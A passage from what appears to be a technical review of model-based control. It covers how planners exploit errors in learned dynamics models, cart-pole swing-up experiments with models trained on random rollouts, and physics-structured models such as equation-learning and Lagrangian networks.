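A real model's errors are correlated across candidate plans, because all candidates start in the same state and pass through the same network, and similar plans give similar rollouts. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.9, the chosen plan among 1,000 equally good ones is overrated by only about 1.0s, because most of the error is common to all the plans and cancels out when the planner compares them.

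Model errors are usually larger away from the training data, which makes the planner favour plans that leave it. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its predicted scores have independent, zero-mean normal errors. The errors have standard deviation s for the 990 plans that stay near the data and 10s for the 10 that leave it. The planner then chooses one of those 10 about 99% of the time and overrates it by about 15s on average. If plans that leave the data are actually worse on average, the planner will regularly choose a bad plan.

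In this example, a planner with only 10 candidates has less than a one-in-ten chance of drawing any plan that leaves the training data. A longer search can therefore produce worse control, although it couldn't when all errors were the same size. The refit in CEM adds to the problem because, once a few overrated plans make up much of the elite, the next round draws most of its samples near them. If the model's error varies smoothly from plan to plan, those samples score well too. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, likewise describes the optimiser as favouring the model's errors in regions without training data.

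Errors that make good plans look bad also do harm. The planner avoids those plans, so it never records the data that would show the mistake. In the linear model of a hanging pole, for example, balancing looks impossible, so the planner would never try it, however long it searched.

### Impossible plans in learned models

Lutter and colleagues compared the reward their planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the exact simulator as its model, but it often did with learned models, especially when two moving bodies touched.

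In the ball-in-a-cup task, the planner tried to move the ball through the bottom of the cup. The learned model predicted collisions correctly when it replayed recorded actions, but the planner had found a sequence of actions for which the model predicted no collision. Lutter and colleagues conclude that modelling contact is less of a problem than the planner exploiting model errors near sharp changes in the dynamics.

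The failure was worse on a simulated humanoid, where the planner found actions that the model predicted would leave the robot floating in mid-air. The predicted reward was too high at nearly every time step, and planning failed to control the robot with any of the learned models. For this task the researchers had about five hours of recordings, including some from a fully trained controller, and they planned with an ensemble of five networks.

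Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, show the same problem in a simulated chemical reactor. They trained a recurrent network on recordings of a conventional controller, then used gradients to plan a rise in the production rate from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, and when they applied it to the simulator, the pressure exceeded the 300-kilopascal limit. They compare planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to a network's input to get a chosen output.

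Boney and colleagues found that neither CEM nor gradient planning exploited the model on the cart-pole after five episodes of training. They had added each episode's data to the training set, so it already included the states that the planner visited. The result therefore doesn't show that a model trained only on random pushes would be safe from exploitation. On the half-cheetah, both planners exploited the model. CEM still reached an average return of 10,955 over full episodes, while gradient planning failed completely.

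The number of actions in a plan may also help explain the difference. Suppose a model's predicted cost has a false slope of size g in each of the n numbers in a plan, and each slope is equally likely to point up or down. A gradient planner can change every number by a small amount d in the favourable direction, which lowers the predicted cost by n·g·d. If a sampling planner instead changes each number by d in a random direction, the best of 1,000 samples lowers the predicted cost by only about 3.2·√n·g·d.

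For a 50-step cart-pole plan, the gradient planner gains about twice as much from the false slopes as a single round of sampling does. For the half-cheetah, with six action values at each of 20 steps, it gains over three times as much, and the ratio keeps growing with n, the number of action values in the plan. Several rounds of CEM can close much of this gap, because each round continues from the last.

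### The model-simulator gap

Agrawal and colleagues measured exploitation by subtracting a plan's predicted cost from the cost it produced in the simulator. They call the difference the model-simulator gap, and a large positive gap means the plan is much worse than the model predicted. They started with DINO-WM, a forward model that predicts features of camera images. On 50 unseen maze problems, the gap grew steadily as gradient planning continued, while CEM had almost no gap.

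They tried two ways of retraining the model. In one, which they call online world modelling, they planned with gradients, executed the plans in the simulator, and trained on the resulting trajectories. This is a form of data aggregation, and it needs a simulator.

The alternative, adversarial training, needs only the original recordings. For each example, Agrawal and colleagues calculated the small change to the state features and action that would most increase the prediction error. They trained the model to predict the original next state from the altered input. This makes the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, so gradients are more likely to point towards a plan that works in practice.

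The table gives results with replanning on 50 problems per task. For the first four tasks it shows the success rate in per cent, so each problem counts for two percentage points. For the last two it shows a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the final shape matches the goal.

| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, online world modelling | Gradients, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
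|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Steering a ball through a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Reaching another room through a door (Wall) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Arranging a rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Arranging loose particles | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

After adversarial training, gradient planning matched or beat CEM on five tasks and came within about two points of it on the particle task, while taking a tenth of the time. Some of its leads were small, such as three problems out of 50 in the maze.

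Online world modelling helped only in the maze, where its success rate was still below CEM's. It did not reduce the model-simulator gap or make the predicted cost noticeably smoother. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause of the gap. They tested only three tasks and added one batch of a particular kind of planner trajectory, so their results don't show that data aggregation is useless in general.

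The result fits the way the models learn. The one-step loss measures prediction error but does not constrain how fast predictions change between training examples. For example, if the predicted cost contains a false ripple 0.01·sin(1000a), where a is an action, the ripple never changes the cost by more than 0.01, so it barely affects CEM. But its slope reaches 10, which can outweigh a true slope of 1.

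Large input changes in adversarial training would teach the model to ignore real differences, because the training target stays the same even though a changed action should usually lead to a changed next state. Agrawal and colleagues found that planning could become much worse when they made the changes to the state features too large.

### Exploitation by longer searches

CEM's gap was small in the maze, but that does not hold for every task. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM with the standard settings of 300 sequences, 30 of them elite, and executed the plan from each round without replanning. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while predicted cost kept falling.

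They define the adversarial rate as the share of problems that were solved in some round but not by the final plan. It was 52% for CEM on Wall and 68% for MPPI. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and six had rates of 8% or less. In a maze with DINO-WM, the rate for CEM was zero, consistent with the tiny gap that Agrawal and colleagues measured in such a task. The rate probably includes some borderline plans that failed by chance in the last round, but chance would not explain why success on Wall fell so steadily.

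Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far actions would move it. The planner chose actions that were too large but reached the goal exactly in the model. After the researchers corrected the positions and continued training, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and success rose to 82%.

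Limiting each action to the range of the training data lowered the rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the rate stayed at 16% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Each action on Cube was ordinary on its own, and only the combination led to a wrong prediction. Neither the predicted cost nor the distance of the predicted states from the training data reliably separated good plans from bad ones, because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked realistic.

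The researchers trained a small network to infer the actions from consecutive predicted states. The planner adds a penalty if the inferred actions don't match the planned ones. Because different actions can lead from one state to the same next state, the network predicts only the sum of each block of five actions. With this penalty, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. The penalty gave no significant gain for the six planners with adversarial rates of 8% or less, and five of their scores fell by 1 to 15 points.

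Replanning hides much of the problem. On Wall, the standard procedure stops after 10 rounds and plans again from wherever the agent ends up, and CEM succeeded 88% of the time after its second plan. On Cube, replanning helped less, raising success from 64% to 70%. But Boney and colleagues point out that a planner that starts from its previous solution keeps optimising against the same model errors, so a few rounds per control step can add up to a long search.

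### Whether a weak search protects against a bad model

A weak search protects the controller only if it stops before reaching plans that the model gets wrong. Stopping CEM early on Wall raised success from 39% to 56%. At least one round produced a successful plan for 82% of the problems, but the best stopping point varied between problems. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point using separate problems, and stopping early did not improve success. Simulating three times as many sequences in each round changed success only slightly, from 39% to 45% on Wall and from 64% to 59% on Cube.

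Even a modest search can find serious errors in the model. The planner that produced the humanoid floating in mid-air sampled 500 action sequences in a single round at each control step.

Following gradients does not always lead to more exploitation of model errors than sampling. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares sampling planners with one that repeatedly solves a simplified, convex version of the problem. All the planners overestimated returns by similar amounts, about 2.1 points at a horizon of 10 steps and 2.5 points at 30 steps. Much of this error came from the model's optimistic estimate of rewards beyond the horizon, which all the planners shared.

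In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed only slightly when a gradient-based controller swung up a two-link pendulum. The researchers think this is probably because the controller uses a short horizon and replans at every step.

A weak search also misses good plans when the model is right. Standard CEM with 100 sequences never opened the door in the sparse-reward task, even with an exact simulator, and MPPI with too little noise never swung up the cart-pole. Swing-up needs several well-timed pushes before the predicted cost falls much, so a planner that searches too weakly to find the model's errors may also miss that sequence of pushes.

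If a planner fails with the exact simulator as its model, its search is too weak. If it succeeds with the simulator but fails with the learned model, the model is at fault. Executing the plan after successive rounds of search then shows whether more search makes the plan worse. Lutter and colleagues tuned their planner on the exact simulator, so their cart-pole results show the effect of the model and its data.

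## Cart-pole swing-up with models trained on random rollouts

Sahoo and colleagues trained two models of a cart-pole on random pushes and used each to control a swing-up. One was an equation-learning network, whose units include sines, cosines, products and divisions, and the other was an ordinary neural network. The controller swung the pole up and held it there when it used the equation-learning network, but only made the pole spin when it used the ordinary one.

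### The experiment

Sahoo and colleagues used the simulated cart-pole from OpenAI Gym, a library of control tasks, and changed it so that every run starts with the pole hanging. For training, they recorded K − 1 rollouts of 1,000 steps (20 seconds) each, with random pushes drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 0.15). They used one more rollout, with actions drawn from the wider N(0, 0.25), to choose among the trained models. K = 2 means one rollout for training and one for selection, or 40 seconds of motion in all.

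The pole's angle in these recordings had a mean of π, where the pole hangs straight down, and a standard deviation of about π/4. Upright, at angle 0, is about four standard deviations from the mean.

They controlled the cart-pole with the random-shooting planner described at the start, using 1,000 sequences per time step and the cost 0.1x² + 0.1x′² − cos θ + 0.02θ′². They do not report the planning horizon. They scored each test run by summing cos θ over its steps. A step counts +1 with the pole upright and −1 with it hanging, and a fast, steady spin averages about 0. They repeated the experiment five times for each K, with ten test runs each time.

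With K = 2, the equation-learning network was usually good enough for a swing-up. With K = 3, the controller also worked despite sensor and action noise. With the ordinary network, the pole swung around and the controller did not come close to stabilising it.

### Where the ordinary network's failure could come from

Sahoo and colleagues measured the angles in the data and the behaviour of the controlled pole, but most of the explanation linking the two is inferred.

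A pole that swings steadily with the measured spread of 45 degrees reaches 64 degrees on each side of the bottom. If its energy instead grew at a constant rate from rest, the last swings reached about 90 degrees. The recording therefore covered a wider range of angles than the 30-degree example used earlier, but it probably held few samples above the horizontal and none near the top. The recorded speeds were probably too low as well. A half-metre pole that swings out to the horizontal passes the bottom at about 6.3 radians per second, and it needs 8.9 to coast to the top.

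Sahoo and colleagues do not report the swing-up network's predictions near upright, so these can only be inferred. The training data probably showed a push having less effect on the pole as it approached horizontal, but little or nothing of how the effect reverses above horizontal. In their regression tests, Sahoo and colleagues used tanh units for the ordinary networks. If the swing-up network had them too, its output would level off, and it might predict that pushes near the top do almost nothing. A network that continued the downward trend could even predict an effect with the right sign but the wrong size. A sign error is therefore only one plausible cause of the failure.

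They also did not compare simulated with real trajectories for this task. When a half-metre pole is near upright, small errors double about every 0.15 seconds, so a simulated rollout that ends there would be unreliable even if the one-step error were moderate.

There is better evidence about the planner, because the same planner and cost function swung the pole up when they used the equation-learning network, which was a good model. The search was therefore strong enough for the task. But without a comparison of predicted and actual cost, we can't tell whether the planner exploited the ordinary network's errors or the network mispredicted every plan that brought the pole near the top.

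One would expect the pole to spin if the model is accurate near the bottom and wrong near the top. The controller can time its pushes well enough to add energy and swing the pole over the top, but it then fails to balance it there. The cost function does little to discourage spinning. The cost is 1 for a pole at rest at the bottom and −1 + 0.02ω² for a pole crossing the top at speed ω, with the cart still and centred. The second cost is lower for any speed below 10 radians per second.

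### How fair the comparison was

The equation-learning network's training used information beyond a few random rollouts. Every 50 epochs (passes through the training data), Sahoo and colleagues drew random inputs from the whole range of states they expected at test time, including states outside the training data. These inputs had no labels, but the training procedure penalised the network if a denominator came out negative or an output exceeded a set limit, which was 10 where they expected outputs between −3 and 3. The penalty rules out formulas that fit the rollouts but give extreme outputs elsewhere, though it gives the network no information about how the pole moves near the top. It also requires the engineer to know the range of states and the rough size of the outputs in advance.

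The selection rollout may have mattered more. A randomly pushed pole gains energy at a rate roughly proportional to the variance of the pushes. The pole in that rollout therefore gained energy about 1.7 times as fast as in training if the second number in N(0, 0.25) is a variance, or about 2.8 times as fast if it is a standard deviation. Since the training swings probably came close to the horizontal, the selection rollout may well have gone above it, into the region where the effect of a push reverses. In the regression tests, 40 labelled points from outside the training range were enough to pick the right formula from more than a hundred candidates. Without such points, the method failed to find most of the randomly generated formulas.

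Extra selection points help only if one of the candidates is right, and in the regression tests they did little for ordinary networks. A fairer test would have trained the ordinary network on both rollouts, so that its weights could fit the wider swings, but Sahoo and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report an ordinary network with the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs, although the equation-learning network had sine and cosine units. The ordinary networks in the regression tests were also small, with at most 20 units per layer.

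The ten test runs in each experiment appear to share one learned model, so the learning step has only five independent trials for each K. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of 55%. The gap between balancing and spinning is probably too large to disappear with more trials, but the success rate at K = 2 is uncertain, and all the results come from one simulated system.

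### Studies that change the data

Separating the effects of data coverage and model class requires testing both kinds of model on both narrow and wide data. Sahoo and colleagues tested both on narrow data. There seems to be no direct replication of their experiment, although swing-up is still a common example. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) uses it to illustrate an agent that learns by trial and error without a dynamics model. Other studies cover parts of the comparison.

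*Reinforcement Learning and Trajectory Planning based on Model Approximation with Neural Networks*, by Pritzkoleit, Knoll and Röbenack, is the most informative study on data coverage. They used a ReLU network with two hidden layers and kept its architecture fixed as the data grew. They trained the first model on five episodes of random actions. They then repeatedly planned a swing-up with the model, ran the resulting controller on the simulated cart-pole, added the new trajectory to the data and retrained. The controller first swung the pole up and stabilised it in the 14th episode, after about 2,500 time steps. After about 3,600 steps, or 72 seconds of motion, it matched a controller that used the true equations.

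Sahoo and colleagues recorded 2,000 steps at K = 2 and 3,000 at K = 3, about as many as Pritzkoleit and colleagues needed, but the two groups' data came from different sources. A failed swing-up provides useful data near upright. A half-metre pole swinging over the top at 4 radians per second spends about a quarter of a second within 30 degrees of upright, which gives a dozen samples per pass at 50 steps a second. Sahoo and colleagues' spinning pole must have produced many such samples, but their experiment did not use them to retrain the model.

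Random starts left Pritzkoleit and colleagues with data concentrated near the hanging position, and training treated the first few samples from elsewhere as outliers. They therefore added a sample only if the current model predicted it badly. After 49 episodes, the final model still made visible errors along the best trajectory, but the swing-up worked.

Their study only partly replaces the missing test. Their network received the sine and cosine of the angle, and they built in the relation between position and velocity. The controller set the cart's acceleration directly, so the network had less of the dynamics to learn. They also planned the whole swing-up in advance instead of using MPC, with a different planner, iLQR, which improves one trajectory at a time using the model's derivatives. All of this stayed the same from the first episode to the last, so the improvement within the study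 came from the data. The results don't show how much of it came from having more data and how much from having better-placed data. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) use the same loop for models that work from camera images, because an agent may not visit all parts of its environment at first. Their tasks include cart-pole swing-up.

*Explore the Context* (2021) varies how the data are chosen while holding their amount constant. Its model takes 30 recorded transitions from the pendulum being controlled as an extra input, and a CEM planner then uses the model for a swing-up. With transitions from an MPC scheme that chose informative actions, the planner did about as well as with the true equations. With 30 random transitions, it did significantly worse. However, the system is a simple pendulum and the transitions only identify which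 pendulum is being controlled, so the result provides little evidence about extrapolation to the upright position.

Random data can also be the better choice. Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, compared two cart-pole datasets, each with 100 trajectories of 200 steps. One came from applying random forces, and the other from a controller that had learned the swing-up over 600,000 steps of trial and error. Their main model, a neural stochastic differential equation, predicts the rate of change of the state plus a random disturbance that grows with distance from the training data. They then trained new controllers by trial and error inside each learned model, rather than using the models for MPC.

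The new controller performed about as well as the original one with the random data but did worse with data from the skilled controller, although the skilled data presumably contained many successful swing-ups. Djeumou and colleagues describe the skilled data as narrower in the state-action space than the random data. A skilled controller tends to take the same action whenever it is in the same state, so its recordings contain little information about what other actions would do there.

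The random dataset must have covered a much wider range of states than the one Sahoo and colleagues recorded. By the earlier calculation, random pushes of up to 10 newtons over 200 steps of 0.02 seconds give a hanging pole only about a seventh of the energy it needs to swing up, so the trajectories probably started from varied states or used larger forces.

Djeumou and colleagues also varied the model, which makes their experiment the closest to a full comparison. Building in the fact that the force enters the equations as a multiplier, acceleration = g₁(state) + g₂(angle, angular velocity) · force, closed the gap on the narrow dataset. An ensemble of five ordinary networks did worse. On the narrow data, its controller performed much better inside the model than on the true system, a clear case of model exploitation. But the ensemble lacked the built-in physics, so this comparison can't separate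 the effect of model class from the effect of how uncertainty was treated.

They point out that learning from 20,000 steps takes 30 times less data than the original controller needed. This saving holds for the random dataset, but the other dataset also required the 600,000 steps used to train the skilled controller.

### Training data that already contain swing-ups

Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, give the upright pole as an example of a region that may be impossible to reach without a sophisticated controller. One way around this is to collect the data with a feedback controller. Gandhi and colleagues took 200 points from a crude one that followed a sine wave. A Gaussian process fitted to those points was enough to swing the pole up, though with some error in the final position.

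de Jong, Shukla and Lazar (2025), in *Deep Operator Neural Network Model Predictive Control*, went much further in this direction. They recorded 1,100 successful swing-ups, each 10 seconds long, from a controller based on the pole's energy, and added disturbances to its forces so that the data also contained other actions. That is about three hours of motion. Their network predicts 40 steps, or four seconds, in a single evaluation, so it never feeds its own predictions back in. Its error on validation data was about 11% of the size of the outputs.

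With this model, MPC swung up and stabilised the pole from several starting states outside the training set, in which every run began with the cart at the same position. But each 0.1-second step took 3.9 seconds to compute, about 39 times too slow for a real cart. De Jong and colleagues did not train the same network on random data or another network on the swing-ups, so the result does not separate the effect of the network from that of the training data. The swing-up data also came from a controller that could already do the task.

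In the simpler test system, the Van der Pol oscillator, the controller stabilised the position at 4, although it hardly exceeded 2 in the training data. Extrapolation may have been harmless here because the control input adds directly to the acceleration, with the same strength and sign in every state, so a model fitted in one region has the right control effect everywhere. In the cart-pole, the effect of the input varies with the state.

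### Studies that change the model

A swing-up experiment with a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, closely resembles Sahoo and colleagues' result. *A General Framework for Structured Learning of Mechanical Systems* (2019) describes the experiment, which used three random seeds and started every model from the same randomly driven trajectory. The models with mechanical structure solved the task, including one that had no knowledge of this particular system. The black-box network did not solve it in the time allowed.

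In this experiment, each model was also trained on trajectories from its own controller, but the black-box network still failed. Adding such data was enough for the ordinary network to succeed on the cart-pole, but this failure suggests it is not always enough on harder systems. The comparison between models is fair only in the first round. In later rounds, each model's training data came partly from its own plans, and a better model could reach more useful states, so differences in performance reflect both data coverage and model class.

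Sparse regression, which fits a weighted sum of a few terms from a list the engineer supplies, can need very little data when the model class is right. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* (2022), a single rollout of 30 steps was enough for an accurate model of the cart-pole, and 20 steps were enough for a pendulum swing-up task. The cart-pole task was balancing, so the result doesn't show whether the model can swing the pole up from the bottom.

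*Neural Dynamical Systems* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2020) also tested balancing, varying both the model and the amount of random data. Every run drew a new pole length, pole mass and cart mass, and began with eight random actions to help the model identify the cart-pole. The controller used random shooting with 1,000 sequences and a horizon of 10 steps. It earned one point for every step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within its limits. Planning with the standard cart-pole, whose masses and length did not match those in the run, earned about 37 points.

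| Model | 1,000 examples | 5,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 41 | 52 | 76 | 86 |
| Ordinary network in continuous time | 46 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 25 | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Sparse regression | 56 | 65 | 66 | 68 |
| Known equations, learned constants | 57 | 71 | 74 | 76 |
| Known equations, learned constants and correction | 60 | 72 | 82 | 86 |

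The standard errors are between 3 and 11 points. The model that added a learned correction to the known equations scored 20 points higher than the ordinary network with 5,000 examples, but had no advantage with 100,000. The recurrent network still scored lower with 100,000 examples, so a large dataset did not help every architecture.

The models in each column learned from the same amount and kind of random data, so differences within a column come from the model, while differences along a row come from the amount of data. Neither comparison tests extrapolation to a distant region, because Mehta and colleagues started every training trajectory within 0.2 radian (about 11 degrees) of upright. Their data already cover the states needed for balancing, and further examples make that coverage denser. More 20-second rollouts like those of Sahoo and colleagues would mostly add swings below the horizontal,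 so an ordinary network might not catch up in the same way.

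## Models with built-in physical structure

Nothing in a plain network ties its predictions near the bottom of the swing to its predictions at the top. An equation does, because the same few coefficients apply at every angle. For the one-metre pole used earlier, with φ as the angle from hanging, the equation of motion has the form

φ″ = [−c₁ sin φ + c₂ F cos φ − c₃ φ′² sin φ cos φ] / (1 + c₃ sin² φ)

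and the true coefficients are c₁ = 10.79, c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.1.

Six seconds of small swings are enough to estimate c₁ to within about 1% and c₂ to within about 0.5%, with 300 samples spread evenly over angles up to 30 degrees on either side of the bottom, random forces of up to 10 newtons and the noise assumed earlier. The fitted equation then gives the force that holds the pole 5 degrees from upright, 0.94 newtons, to within about 1%, even though every sample was at least 150 degrees from the top.

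The third coefficient, c₃, is harder to estimate because in a free 30-degree swing the squared-speed term never exceeds 0.05 rad/s², a tenth of the noise. The recording therefore leaves c₃ uncertain by about half its value. The same term is more than thirty times as large when a pole coasting up to the top passes the 45-degree mark at 5.8 rad/s. The error in c₃ then changes the predicted acceleration by about 7%, which feedback can correct.

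If a model's equations have the right form, how accurately it extrapolates depends on how precisely the data determine each coefficient. The methods below differ in how much of that form the engineer has to supply.

### The equation-learning network

In the network that Sahoo and colleagues used for their swing-up, training determines the form of the model but can build it only from a restricted set of functions. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, as in an ordinary network. An ordinary network feeds these sums to one kind of unit, such as tanh, while theirs uses four: identity (which passes its input on unchanged), sine, cosine, and a product unit that multiplies two sums. The output layer divides one weighted sum by another.

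Two hidden layers are enough to represent the pole's dynamics. The first can compute sin φ, cos φ, sin 2φ, cos 2φ and φ′², and pass F on. The second computes the products F cos φ and φ′² sin 2φ. Because sin φ cos φ = ½ sin 2φ and sin² φ = ½(1 − cos 2φ), weighted sums of these terms give the numerator and the denominator, and the output unit divides the first by the second.

Division is hard to train because the quotient and its slope grow without bound as the denominator nears zero. Sahoo and colleagues allow only positive denominators because, they argue, real systems never produce infinite values. Their unit returns a/b when b is above a threshold and zero otherwise, and a penalty pushes small denominators back up. The threshold falls from 1 to about 0.007 over 20,000 passes through the data.

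A network with all its connections active would amount to a formula with hundreds of terms. To get a short one, they add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and apply it in phases:

1. For the first quarter of training there is no penalty, because weights that start under one can get stuck at zero before they reach the right sign.
2. From then until 95% of the way through, the penalty is on, and many weights shrink to almost nothing.
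3. For the last 5%, the penalty is off, and every weight smaller than 0.001 stays at exactly zero. The penalty had also shrunk the weights that the formula needs, and these now return to the values that fit the data best.

Training with different penalty strengths and numbers of layers produces many candidate formulas. Without data from outside the training range, Sahoo and colleagues pick the candidate with the smallest ½v² + ½s². Here v is the validation error and s is the number of units in use, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. With about 40 labelled points from outside the range, they replace s with the error on those points. Also counting units made the choice worse in that case, possibly because a correct formula can use trigonometric identities that take more units but are easier to find.

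### How well the network recovers equations

In the simplest test, Sahoo and colleagues trained on 10,000 noisy points from the function sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1), with both inputs between −1 and 1, then tested outside that range, up to ±2. All ten training runs found the formula. On three of four longer formulas with four inputs, the typical error outside the training range was 0.01, no larger than the noise. The fourth needed three hidden layers, and only about half the runs found it, even with 40 points from outside the training range. Tanh networks had errors between 0.46 and 0.86 on the three harder formulas.

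The test closest to the running example is the spring-held cart-pendulum mentioned earlier:

| Method | Error inside the training range | Error outside, median | Error outside, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation-learning network | 0.010 | 0.06 | 4.20 |
| Same, without division units | 0.010 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Tanh network | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Eureqa (evolutionary formula search) | 0.012 | 0.19 | 17.2 |

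The methods have practically the same error inside the training range, so held-out data from that range would give no reason to prefer one. The network without division units had the sines, cosines and products that the equation needs, but it extrapolated no better than the tanh network because the equation also needs division.

The full network's median error outside the training range was six times its error inside, so a typical run probably found a close approximation rather than the exact equation. One run in ten had an error more than four times that of always predicting zero. A wrong formula can be much worse than a plain network because nothing limits how fast its output grows.

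This test is limited evidence about control for two reasons. First, 40 points from outside the training range helped select the model, and an engineer with data from only small swings would not have them. On one randomly generated formula, the worst of ten runs had an error of 0.06 when selection used such points and 4.65 when it used validation error and simplicity. Second, the spring-held system had no control force, so the test does not show how well the network learns the effect of a push. The swing-up experiment did depend on that effect, and it usually worked.

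### Sparse regression over a library of terms

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) builds a formula from candidate terms chosen by the engineer, such as φ, sin φ, F, F cos φ and φ′² sin φ, instead of searching over possible formulas. It evaluates each term at every sample and fits the coefficients by ordinary least squares. It then deletes terms with small coefficients, refits the rest and repeats until the list stops changing. Each fit is a linear regression, so it is fast and has no random starting point that could lead to a bad solution.

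The pole's denominator does not fit this scheme directly, because c₃ appears inside it. Multiplying it out gives

φ″ = −c₁ sin φ + c₂ F cos φ − c₃ (φ′² sin φ cos φ + φ″ sin² φ)

which is again a weighted sum, at the price of using the measured acceleration, usually a noisy quantity, as an input.

Most of the physical knowledge is in the list of candidate terms. Over swings of 30 degrees, the columns for φ and sin φ have a correlation of 0.9999, so the regression can easily keep the wrong one. Deleting small terms does not help, since both fit well on their own. An engineer who knows that the pole returns to the same place after a full turn can remove the ambiguity by leaving φ off the list.

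### Lagrangian and Hamiltonian networks

Engineers often know that a machine consists of rigid parts without having its equations. Lagrangian mechanics derives the motion of any such machine from two functions of its position q: the mass matrix H(q), which sets the kinetic energy ½ q′ᵀ H(q) q′, and the potential energy V(q). With τ for the applied forces, the equation of motion is

H q″ + H′ q′ − ½ ∂(q′ᵀ H q′)/∂q + ∂V/∂q = τ

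*Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (Lutter and Peters, 2021) uses one network for the mass matrix H and another for the potential energy V, and computes all the derivatives automatically. The first network outputs a triangular matrix. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose and adding a small constant to the diagonal gives H, which guarantees that any motion has positive kinetic energy. Training adjusts both networks until the equation of motion reproduces the measured forces and accelerations, so it requires no energy measurements.

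For the cart-pole, the mass matrix has the constants M + m and ml² on its diagonal and −ml cos φ off it, and the potential energy is −mgl cos φ. The networks that learn these quantities never receive velocity as an input, because the model gets the squared-speed term in the equations of motion by differentiating the off-diagonal entry. If the networks have learned that entry from slow swings, the model also predicts fast swings through the same angles.

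The structure does not help in this way with angles, because H and V are ordinary networks of position. Lutter and Peters point out that the potential energy is arbitrary outside the training domain. If the recording stays within 30 degrees of the bottom, the model's value for −ml cos φ, an entry of H, can also be wrong at the top, and the sign of that entry determines which way a push turns the pole. A Lagrangian network trained on a gently pushed, hanging pole could therefore make the same sign error as a plain network.

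A Hamiltonian network uses momentum, p = H q′, instead of velocity. It learns the total energy E = ½ pᵀH⁻¹p + V, and the motion follows from q′ = ∂E/∂p and p′ = −∂E/∂q + τ. This avoids inverting a learned matrix, which can be numerically unstable. But sensors do not measure momentum, and calculating it requires the unknown masses, so Lutter and Peters used only the Lagrangian version on real machines.

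A test on a simulated two-link pendulum measured how long each model's predictions stayed within roughly 5 degrees of the truth. With 100,000 training samples from the whole state space, the Lagrangian network lasted 5.6 seconds on average, the Hamiltonian network 5.1 and a plain network 2.5. With 2,500 samples from letter-drawing motions, the Lagrangian network lasted 2.3 seconds, the Hamiltonian 2.9 and the plain network 1.8. A third physics-based design learned the Lagrangian as a single network, without separating kinetic and potential energy. It lasted 3.6 seconds with the large dataset, but for some samples its mass matrix was nearly impossible to invert, and the predicted accelerations became extremely large.

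Learned energies can differ from textbook ones because multiplying a Lagrangian by a constant does not change the motion when no outside forces act. In *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026), the learned Lagrangians did not match the expected ones but were apparently valid descriptions of the same system. *Investigating Lagrangian Neural Networks for Infinite Horizon Planning in Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that Lagrangian models of a four-legged robot needed fewer training samples than a plain network but are hard to scale up because the number of parameters grows.

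### Faster motion on a simulated and a real arm

Lutter and Peters tested extrapolation to higher speeds on four joints of a Barrett WAM, a cable-driven robot arm. They trained each model on one set of movements and then had the arm repeat the movements faster. The controller used the model in reverse to calculate the torques for a desired movement and added ordinary feedback to correct the remaining error, so the experiment did not test MPC.

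In simulation, the plain network tracked best at the training speed, but the Lagrangian network did better at higher speeds. Classical system identification, which was given the arm's geometry and fitted only its constants, did even better. Running the same path at twice the speed quadruples the accelerations and the squared speeds, so the same error in the mass matrix produces four times the torque error. The Lagrangian network had only a local approximation of that matrix.

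On the physical arm, the plain network tracked best at the training speed and also extrapolated better than the Lagrangian network. Both got worse as the speed rose. System identification degraded less, although it tracked less accurately at the training speed. Lutter and Peters attribute the reversal to the arm's cables, which can go slack without the motor-side sensors detecting it, so the arm is not the rigid body that the Lagrangian network assumes.

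An energy-based controller using Lagrangian networks also swung up a real cart-pole and a real Furuta pendulum, whose pole hangs from a rotating arm. The 200 seconds of training data already contained swing-ups, so the experiment tested accuracy and not extrapolation. System identification failed on the Furuta pendulum, because having the right equations does not help much if the data barely determine their coefficients. The machine is so small that measurement noise distorted the regression, which underestimated the masses, and the controller then applied too little torque.

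### Friction and forces that absorb the physics

The basic Lagrangian network conserves energy, but real machines lose it. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, simulated a double pendulum with friction ranging from zero to twice that of a real one in their laboratory. They measured the time until a prediction was off by half a turn, up to a limit of five seconds.

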